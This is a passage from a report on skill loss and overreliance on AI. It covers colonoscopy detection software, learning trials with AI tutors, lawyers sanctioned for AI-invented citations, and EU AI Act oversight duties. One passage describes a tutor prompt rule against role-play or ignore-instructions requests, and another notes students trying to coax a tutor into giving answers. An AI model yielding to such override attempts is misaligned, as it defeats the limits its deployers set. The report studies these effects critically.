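| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Unaided detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. It also could not have detected a loss confined to very small growths. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software.

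A Japanese study casts doubt on this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a hospital with the software in half its examination rooms. These doctors also switched between aided and unaided work, but their unaided detection did not decline. However, they may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), was favourable but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

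On this evidence, a lasting loss of skill looks unlikely over a few months to a few years. A temporary lapse on days without the software is still plausible, but the main evidence for it is the Polish study, whose result has several other possible explanations.

### When the loss matters

Suppose the Polish result is real. Whether it matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the software and how much it helps them the rest of the time. Let a be the share of examinations in which the software is running, G the gain in detection with it, and D the drop without it, both compared with doctors who have never used it. Total detection rises when

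a × G > (1 − a) × D

Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it. If detection rises by 8 points in examinations with AI and falls by 6 points in those without it, the software raises the overall detection rate when it is used in more than 43% of examinations. The drop would have little effect on the overall rate at a hospital that uses the software nearly all the time.

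But Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that in some trials, the doctors working without AI had been using it on other days. If their unaided detection had already fallen by 6 points, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only 2 points, and the software would have to run in more than 75% of examinations to make up for the loss. In the Polish figures, taken at face value, detection was lower than before even with the software on, so no amount of use would make up for it.

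The gain also depends on the doctor's experience. In Norway, only the less experienced doctors found more with the software. A 2026 trial among highly experienced doctors, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found no benefit. Zhou's hospital stopped using the software after its doctors detected adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it. It therefore seems that experienced doctors gain the least from the software and risk losing the most skill. Trainees gain more, but they might never learn to work without it.

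It isn't clear how much either the gain or the loss affects patients' health. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were mostly tiny. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software was introduced as before, but too few to rule out a large change. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that detection software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

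Some suspect that the software distracts doctors from what matters. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that doctors in the Japanese study found 16 invasive cancers with the software and 31 without it, in groups of equal size. The Japanese team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured. This defence is reasonable, but such differences could also have affected the study's result on deskilling, which makes that result less reassuring.

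Some lost skills don't matter. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who points out that few doctors today could examine a heart as their predecessors did before the stethoscope. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad says AI is different because people have to supervise it. Its accuracy can change as patients and equipment change, and the people supervising it have to be able to notice.

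### Monitoring and unaided practice

A hospital that wants to notice a decline has to start measuring detection before it installs the software. In their 2025 position statement for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend tracking detection before, during and after the software's introduction. They also say that hospitals might withdraw the software if it does harm, and might need a period without it to see what doctors can do alone. Van de Sande and colleagues would track detection with and without AI separately. A combined figure could stay level while unaided detection fell.

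A hospital needs roughly 800 unaided examinations before AI is introduced and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A doctor who does 20 a month would take more than three years to do the second 800. Hospitals can realistically monitor whole departments or pool their figures with other hospitals, but they will rarely be able to tell that a particular doctor has got worse until long afterwards.

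Van de Sande and colleagues also propose scheduled sessions with the software off. These can cause more missed adenomas than they prevent. If the software raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, switching it off for one examination in ten means that doctors miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. If the software is out of order for 1% of examinations, and the sessions completely prevent a 6-point drop in detection during those failures, they prevent missed adenomas in only 0.6 patients per 1,000. The sessions make more sense for experienced doctors, whose detection rates fall little without the software. Practice on a simulator, which van de Sande and colleagues also mention, avoids the harm to patients altogether.

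The Polish doctors already worked unaided in almost half of their examinations after the software arrived. If using it on the other days caused the fall in detection rates, frequent unaided practice did not prevent it. Longer periods without the software might work better than alternating days, if Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect wears off. Mori told Scientific American that there is currently "no established solution against deskilling".

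The best-known model comes from aviation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload is low. Practice probably helps. In a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, cited in Budzyń and colleagues' reply, long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew a manual landing approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. But the study did not test the FAA's advice, which may not have changed what pilots do. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. A hospital could monitor this better, because it can record every unaided examination and what the doctor found.

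### When the software fails

In the Science Media Centre's collection, the computer scientist Catherine Menon warns that a cyberattack could suddenly leave doctors without AI support they have become used to. The consequences for colonoscopy are limited, since a doctor can finish the examination without the software. The hospital mainly has to decide in advance which patients to examine anyway and which to postpone. Postponed patients would have to empty their bowels again before the new appointment. For those who go ahead, the hospital could allow more time or have a second person watch the screen.

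A gradual decline in the software's accuracy is harder to plan for, because the boxes keep appearing on the screen and nobody has an obvious reason to switch the software off. The hospital would have to spot the decline in its figures for aided examinations. It would also need unaided examinations from the same months to tell whether the software or the patients had changed, which is another reason to keep doing some examinations without the software.

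## Learning with AI help: trials in programming and mathematics

The Polish doctors had decades of practice before they began using the detection software. Someone who learns a subject with AI help from the start may never acquire the skill, which some researchers in medical education call never-skilling. To find out whether this happens, researchers give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group of learners, then test everyone without it.

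### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), working with the AI company Anthropic, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes in total to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. They all then took a quiz, without AI, that covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

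The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, according to UT Austin's *AI & Our Work*, but this could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the programmers without AI. The paper also puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, which would be about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on finding bugs. The programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves, while those with AI typically ran into one.

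Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| They asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| It wrote code, then they asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
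| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people who kept asking about concepts or explanations averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more skilled. The 86% also comes from only two people. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so extra effort probably helps only if it involves thinking.

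The trial lasted about an hour. The programmers earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for a job. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which write and run whole programs and require even less from the user.

### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial with nearly a thousand students. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students did practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers. The chatbot and the tutor both used GPT-4. The table shows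 average scores, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with no AI, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised from books. The confidence interval for the difference in exam scores runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so the tutor may have slightly lowered their scores.

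Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, although it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Students did worse on practice problems where the chatbot tended to use a wrong method, but not on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. The most common messages to the chatbot asked for the answer. Many students were evidently copying, and a more accurate chatbot would give them even less reason to work through the problems.

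The two AI versions looked the same and differed only in their prompts, the instructions that the model receives before the student's first message. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes both prompts. The chatbot was supposed to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions. The tutor was supposed to ask for the student's own work first, reveal as little as possible, and never give the full solution, even if the student asked it to play a role or ignore its instructions. The tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

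The trial is evidence for a deployment control because rewriting the prompt removed nearly all of the harm without changing the model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that any deployer could do the same, so a school doesn't have to wait for the developer to change anything. But the trial cannot separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of the teachers' notes, which somebody had to write for every problem. Staff also stopped students from opening other websites, whereas a student doing homework can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot in another tab.

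### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also give up more easily after AI help. In the first of three trials, online participants did 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

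However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant helped weak participants pass that test. In the second trial, they screened people before providing any AI, and the gap shrank. People who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. They also skipped more, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could now be due to chance. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% and skipped 8%, while those who had not solved 89% and skipped 1%. Unaided performance fell in all three trials, but the evidence on persistence is less consistent.

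As with the programmers, how people used AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, participants chose for themselves which to ask for. Their pay also did not depend on getting problems right, and they took the test immediately. Some may simply have been reluctant to go back to doing fractions by hand, and that reluctance could wear off by the next day.

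### When AI tutoring raised scores

Other trials have found that AI help improved learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied an economics textbook for 25 minutes, then took a test that paid them for each right answer. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the book. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* describes a trial by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes in which undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with a chatbot were still ahead of those who studied without one a week later.

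In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, half the classes used a guided-learning mode of Google's chatbot in some mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google was testing its own product, and teachers planned the lessons, paired students and led discussions, so the chatbot probably accounts for only part of the gain.

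A hint-only tutor had a smaller effect in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same gain as from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. The median student sent the tutor no messages on two thirds of the days they practised. Chalkbeat reports that some students tried to talk it into giving them the answers.

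Two other trials from 2026 had more favourable results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students whose instructors had designed AI tools for their own courses. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British science students who revised with an AI platform averaged 13.95 marks, compared with 11.39 for those who revised without it. But 31% of the students never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without AI, which could have distorted the result.

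The main reason for these conflicting results seems to be what learners asked AI to do. The programmers, the Turkish students and the people doing fractions could all have AI complete the task for them. The economics students had a text to understand and no answers to copy, and in Sierra Leone only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. Hindustan Times describes an observational study of 27,000 Chinese pupils in which AI users scored 20% lower in exams, mainly when they had rushed their homework.

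A Stanford review of 52 studies, covered in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), found that students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when it did their work, though neither use helped consistently. Meltzer reports in *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* that tools made for education were not necessarily better than general chatbots, so a school should not assume that a product helps because its maker calls it a tutor.

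### Which skills are worth keeping

Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because a programmer who forgets a command can look it up. They tested reading code and finding bugs because people need these skills to judge code that AI has written. A calculator can work out fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that students who don't understand them cannot go on to algebra.

If a skill is useful mainly for checking the tool, an employer can estimate what it is worth by extending the bookkeeper's formula, in which p was the error rate and L the loss from a missed error. For a worker who checks N outputs, training that costs T and raises the chance of catching an error from d₀ to d₁ pays when

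N × p × (d₁ − d₀) × L > T

Suppose a programmer reviews 2,000 pieces of AI-written code a year, 2% of them contain a bug, and each missed bug costs $500. Training that raises her detection rate from 20% to 50% catches 12 more bugs, which saves $6,000 a year. If a better model reduces the share of code with bugs to 0.1%, the same training saves only $300 a year, and her employer could reasonably let her reviewing skill decline. That would be a bad decision if a single bug could shut down a hospital. The calculation also leaves out whatever else the skill makes it possible to learn, so it is little use for deciding what to teach children.

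### Supervising work one never learned

Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers who learn with AI may be unable to supervise it, because the AI group did much worse at finding bugs in the quiz. This is plausible, but they did not test how well anyone supervised an AI system.

People sometimes supervise work they could not do themselves. A shop owner can compare an accountant's closing balance with the bank statement, and in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, checking a route could take much less work than finding one. A manager who cannot program can still run the program, but someone has to know what to test. A program that retrieves records may work until a record is missing, and a supervisor who never learned how such programs fail may not think to test that case.

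Besides having the skill to do the work, supervisors need to know how it can go wrong and have a reason to check it. The Turkish students knew arithmetic, but many still handed in the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes. An employer whose junior staff learn only by delegating may not notice a problem for years, because the senior staff who review the work learned to do it by hand. Bainbridge saw the same thing in the first automated plants.

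### What schools and employers can set

Fischer and colleagues expected students to benefit from working alone before using AI, so they made some read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those who had the tutor throughout, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). They also had ten fewer minutes with the tutor, so the order may not have caused the lower scores. Reading first also differs from attempting a problem first, which none of these trials compared with asking AI straight away.

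An employer could limit new staff to asking AI about concepts during their first tasks with an unfamiliar tool, then allow generated code once they pass a test. In the Trio trial, programmers who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had AI write everything. The rule would slow beginners much more where an agent can do a day of their work in minutes.

Hint-only modes work best where learners cannot switch to another chatbot, such as in a supervised classroom. Shen and Tamkin mention that ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code already have learning modes, which an employer could make the default for trainees. Learners also need a reason to use the hints. FutureEd describes an experiment with more than 6,000 Tennessee middle schoolers, who learned slightly more when an AI tutor explained their mistakes and they then had to answer three questions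 in a row correctly on the same skill. Liu and colleagues expect hint-only modes to be "band-aids", because learners will still be tempted to hand over the work.

Schools and employers also need to test people without AI, because work done with it can be a poor guide to what they have learned. Learners' own impressions can mislead too. In the Turkish trial, students with the hint-giving tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. Practice scores in the trial counted towards final grades, which gave students with the ordinary chatbot a reason to copy its answers. A school could remove that reason by grading only unaided work.

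Someone has to supervise these tests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. They then recruited from another platform and checked screen recordings. An employer can test staff who will review AI's work by planting a few errors in real output and counting how many they find. Staff who miss most of the errors should not approve that work alone.

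## Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers have left an unusually public record of what happens when professionals approve AI's work without checking it. They support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a language model asked for such decisions may invent them, including the party names, year and page number. Anyone with access to a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists. When a lawyer has cited one that doesn't, judges often describe in detail how it happened.

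The first widely publicised example was Mata v. Avianca, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023. Two lawyers had filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty, and according to the legal data company Vaquill, the judge found that the lawyers had consciously avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements to the court. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other professionals from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that hope naive.

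### From draft to sanction

*LNU v. Blanche* (2026) is one of the most detailed recent accounts. In it, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disciplined two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, who represented a family seeking asylum. The lawyers' opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. At least four groups of people could have noticed the errors before the judges raised them.

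| Stage | Who could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A law graduate without a licence, who wrote the arguments and found the cases | Probably used AI, which the firm prohibited, and did not check the citations, which the firm required |
| Signing | Sethi | Reviewed the brief but left the citations to the writer |
| Answering | The government's lawyers | Did not mention the invented cases, for reasons the order does not give |
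| Preparing for the hearing | Rounds | Found both invented cases and told Sethi |

Rounds found the errors in the last check, which took place only because the judges refused both sides' request to decide the appeal without a hearing.

Sethi then asked to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support the brief's claims either. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. The judges looked at Sethi's briefs in two other appeals and found five more citations of nonexistent cases, including "Eduardo" again.

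In June 2026 the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It wrote that it might have imposed a lighter sanction if they had admitted the probable use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief. Their clients won the appeal.

The order does not name the AI tool or record a prompt. The early steps are clearer in Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers, a Louisiana case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). A lawyer had Anthropic's Claude write a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in the draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations. He fined the lawyer $1,000.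 The clerk had caught errors in the first draft, but a language model's corrected draft is new output and needs to be checked again.

More AI review does not replace a lawyer's own check of the citations. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed all 14.

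### Is the problem shrinking?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It grew from about 712 cases (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 eleven months later, in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But new cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth, compared with about 220 over 54 days at the third quarter's pace.

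Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes tests of 20 models in which the newest almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

However, part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. That is about 230 more than the database held when the year began, so he seems to have added many decisions months after judges wrote them. He has had the least time to find decisions from the latest quarters. Decisions also lag behind filings. In LNU, more than seven months passed between the hearing and the sanctions.

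Invented cases are also the easiest errors to find. The Ninth Circuit warned that citing real cases for things they do not establish may be more dangerous in the long run, because someone has to read the case to notice the error. It cited tests from 2024 in which AI research tools made for lawyers gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those tools have probably improved, but if models stop inventing cases before they stop misdescribing real ones, the database will understate the problem.

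A case enters the database only if somebody notices the error and a judge writes about it. *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025) quotes Charlotin: "I can only cover cases where people got caught." A brief in a dispute that settles early may never get a close reading.

In October 2026 Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Other counts differ because they use other definitions. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists reading published judgments found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reaches 100 for the United Kingdom by including suspected cases.

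### Overreliance in the AI Incident Database

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count cases of overreliance in every field, not just law. They took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and gave the title and description of each to the language models GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same instructions. Overreliance included trusting a system without adequate checking or supervision, but not errors by the system alone, scams or deliberate misuse. They counted an entry only if all three models labelled it as overreliance, which left 147 entries, or 11%.

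To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 entries without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. Chance would have produced agreement on about 53. The published figures imply that the researcher found overreliance in 26 of the 37 entries that the models had labelled as overreliance and in 11 of the 63 that they had not. If the same proportions held across the whole database, the true number of entries showing overreliance would be about 310, more than twice the published count.

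That estimate is shaky because the paper describes the test inconsistently. Ibrahim and colleagues write that they drew 50 of the 100 entries from those the models had labelled as overreliance, but their results table implies the number was 37. They recommend using the labels only to describe trends, and would want more human raters and a larger sample before making stronger claims.

Reported overreliance incidents increased between 2015 and 2025, but so did AI use and the reporting of AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database (2026) also depends on what its editors hear about. It lists LNU under October 2025, the month of the hearing, but the entry dates from July 2026, after the sanctions. The court cases Charlotin has collected alone now outnumber all the incidents that Ibrahim and colleagues analysed.

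A growing count therefore doesn't show that AI users are making mistakes more often. Let N be the number of filings written with AI, r the share that contain an invented citation, and f the share of those that end up in a published decision. The number of recorded cases is

N × r × f

Suppose lawyers write 10,000 briefs with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and a tenth of those briefs lead to a decision, giving 20 recorded cases. If lawyers write 50,000 such briefs the next year and the error rate halves to 1%, the count rises to 50, although each brief is half as likely to contain an invented case. A falling count is also ambiguous, because judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem.

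To estimate a rate, researchers have to check every document or a random sample. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes such an audit in medicine. Researchers looked up 97.1 million references from 2.47 million papers and found 4,046 whose titles matched nothing in four large databases. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. This is a rate for medical papers, not an error rate for AI, since nobody knows which authors used AI. A court could estimate the rate for legal briefs by looking up the citations in a few thousand randomly chosen filings.

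### What courts and firms have tried

Many of the new rules restate a duty that lawyers already had. The Ninth Circuit treats a signature as a statement that the signer has reviewed the filing and is responsible for its accuracy, whoever or whatever wrote it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change in one state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule removes any excuse, but it might not have changed what Sethi did, since he was already ignoring the older duty.

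Certificates of AI use go further. For two years, every filing from Sethi's firm must include a sworn statement that discloses whether anyone used generative AI, names the tool, and certifies that the signer has personally reviewed the filing and that every citation refers to a real authority. The disclosure requirement would have done little in the original case. Sethi and Rounds said they had not suspected AI because the firm banned it, so Sethi could have sworn in good faith that nobody had used any. The ban may have made things worse by giving the writers a reason to hide their use of AI and the lawyers a reason not to look for it. Certifying the citations is more useful, because the signer can't honestly do it without checking them. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered requiring certificates from everyone and decided against it.

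Fines are usually small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American cases that involved lawyers and monetary sanctions, including awards of legal fees. If one in twenty filings with invented cases led to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine would be $150 per filing, which is probably less than the value of the time needed to read every case in a long brief. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may be a stronger deterrent, but it doesn't always work. In Flycatcher, the lawyer kept citing nonexistent cases after the judge had demanded an explanation, including one in the explanation itself. The judge eventually entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

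Some judges now hold supervisors liable. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a Californian lawyer had to pay $1,001, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed invented citations. This puts pressure on the person who can change how a firm works. Other judges have criticised opposing lawyers for not noticing invented citations, according to an ABA Journal article reposted by Currier (2026). Opposing lawyers have a good reason to check, since an invented case discredits the side that cited it. But in Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a Mississippi fee dispute described by the law firm Steptoe, both sides had filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

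Automated checks look most promising for catching cases that don't exist, because software can look up every citation in seconds. Charlotin has built such a checker, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider automatic checks for courts in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* A simple lookup would have caught "Eduardo" and "Lay", and a text search would have caught the misattributed quotations. Neither would have caught the reply brief's use of a real case, Singh v. Gonzales, to support a point about witness credibility that the decision does not discuss.

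There is no good evidence yet that any of these measures reduces errors. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, despite the sanctions. This rise may reflect lawyers' growing use of AI, and the later decline may reflect better models, so neither shows whether sanctions work. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make American courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a more complete count but would still miss everyone who wasn't caught. A better test would sample filings before and after some courts adopt a rule, and compare them with filings from courts that don't.

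### An order that nobody verified

*Payne v. State* (2026), a Supreme Court of Georgia case, shows how invented citations can pass through several offices. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft a proposed order for the judge to issue and the briefs opposing Payne's request, and she did not verify the citations.

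The trial judge's order refusing a new trial contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. Law & Crime reports that the proposed order was 37 pages long and the final one 33, so somebody had evidently edited it without removing the false citations. On appeal, Leslie filed another brief with bad citations. The District Attorney's name was also on the briefs, and only the state's highest court raised the problem.

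Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less on a shared task because each expects the others to do it. The opinion does not record what everyone assumed, but the District Attorney's office had a qualified prosecutor to rely on, and the judge had a draft from a public office whose briefs had already cited the same cases.

Adding reviewers can let more errors through. One careful reader who catches 80% of errors lets 20% through. If three readers each catch only 20%, because they expect the others to find the rest, together they let 51% through.

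The justices suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and directed the trial court to write a new order without using a draft from either side. The majority also admonished the District Attorney's office, where Leslie worked. Two justices objected that the District Attorney must be able to trust her staff, and that she had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new procedures. The majority has the better argument. Trusting staff is reasonable when an office has some way of finding out whether they check their work, and the District Attorney promised to add AI to the office's policies only after the court had found the errors.

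Judges' staff make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used AI on a federal judge's order. The order cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. The court said the original draft should never have been docketed. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the judge's later injunction and reassigned the case.

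An organisation can reduce the risk by naming one person for each document who must open every source the document cites. Sethi's firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read all of its writers' briefs. But Sethi could then rely on that lawyer instead of checking the briefs. As with trainees, the firm could plant errors to find out whether anyone is still checking.

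## The European human oversight duty and a way to test it

The law firm in LNU required someone to check every citation, and nobody did until the judges insisted on a hearing. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing borrowers, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Colonoscopy software probably counts as high-risk, but a general chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief does not.

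### What the Act requires

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is aimed mainly at providers, the Act's term for developers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Providers can build these safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

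The duty is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate, although these authorities are among the most likely users.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend and report a system that may be dangerous. Employers must also tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at work.

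Article 4 covers what staff know about AI and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures that support staff's knowledge. They need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stated reason for the change was the burden on smaller companies. Even under the old wording, the European Commission had advised that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew.

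The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Staff knowledge (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26), listed uses such as hiring and lending | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Oversight, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
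| Oversight, systems already in use or on sale by those dates | Only after a significant change of design |
| Oversight, existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems also covers new copies of the same model. A private clinic that buys colonoscopy software in 2029 might therefore fall outside both articles if the manufacturer first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed it. For regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where existing safety law protects people equally well.

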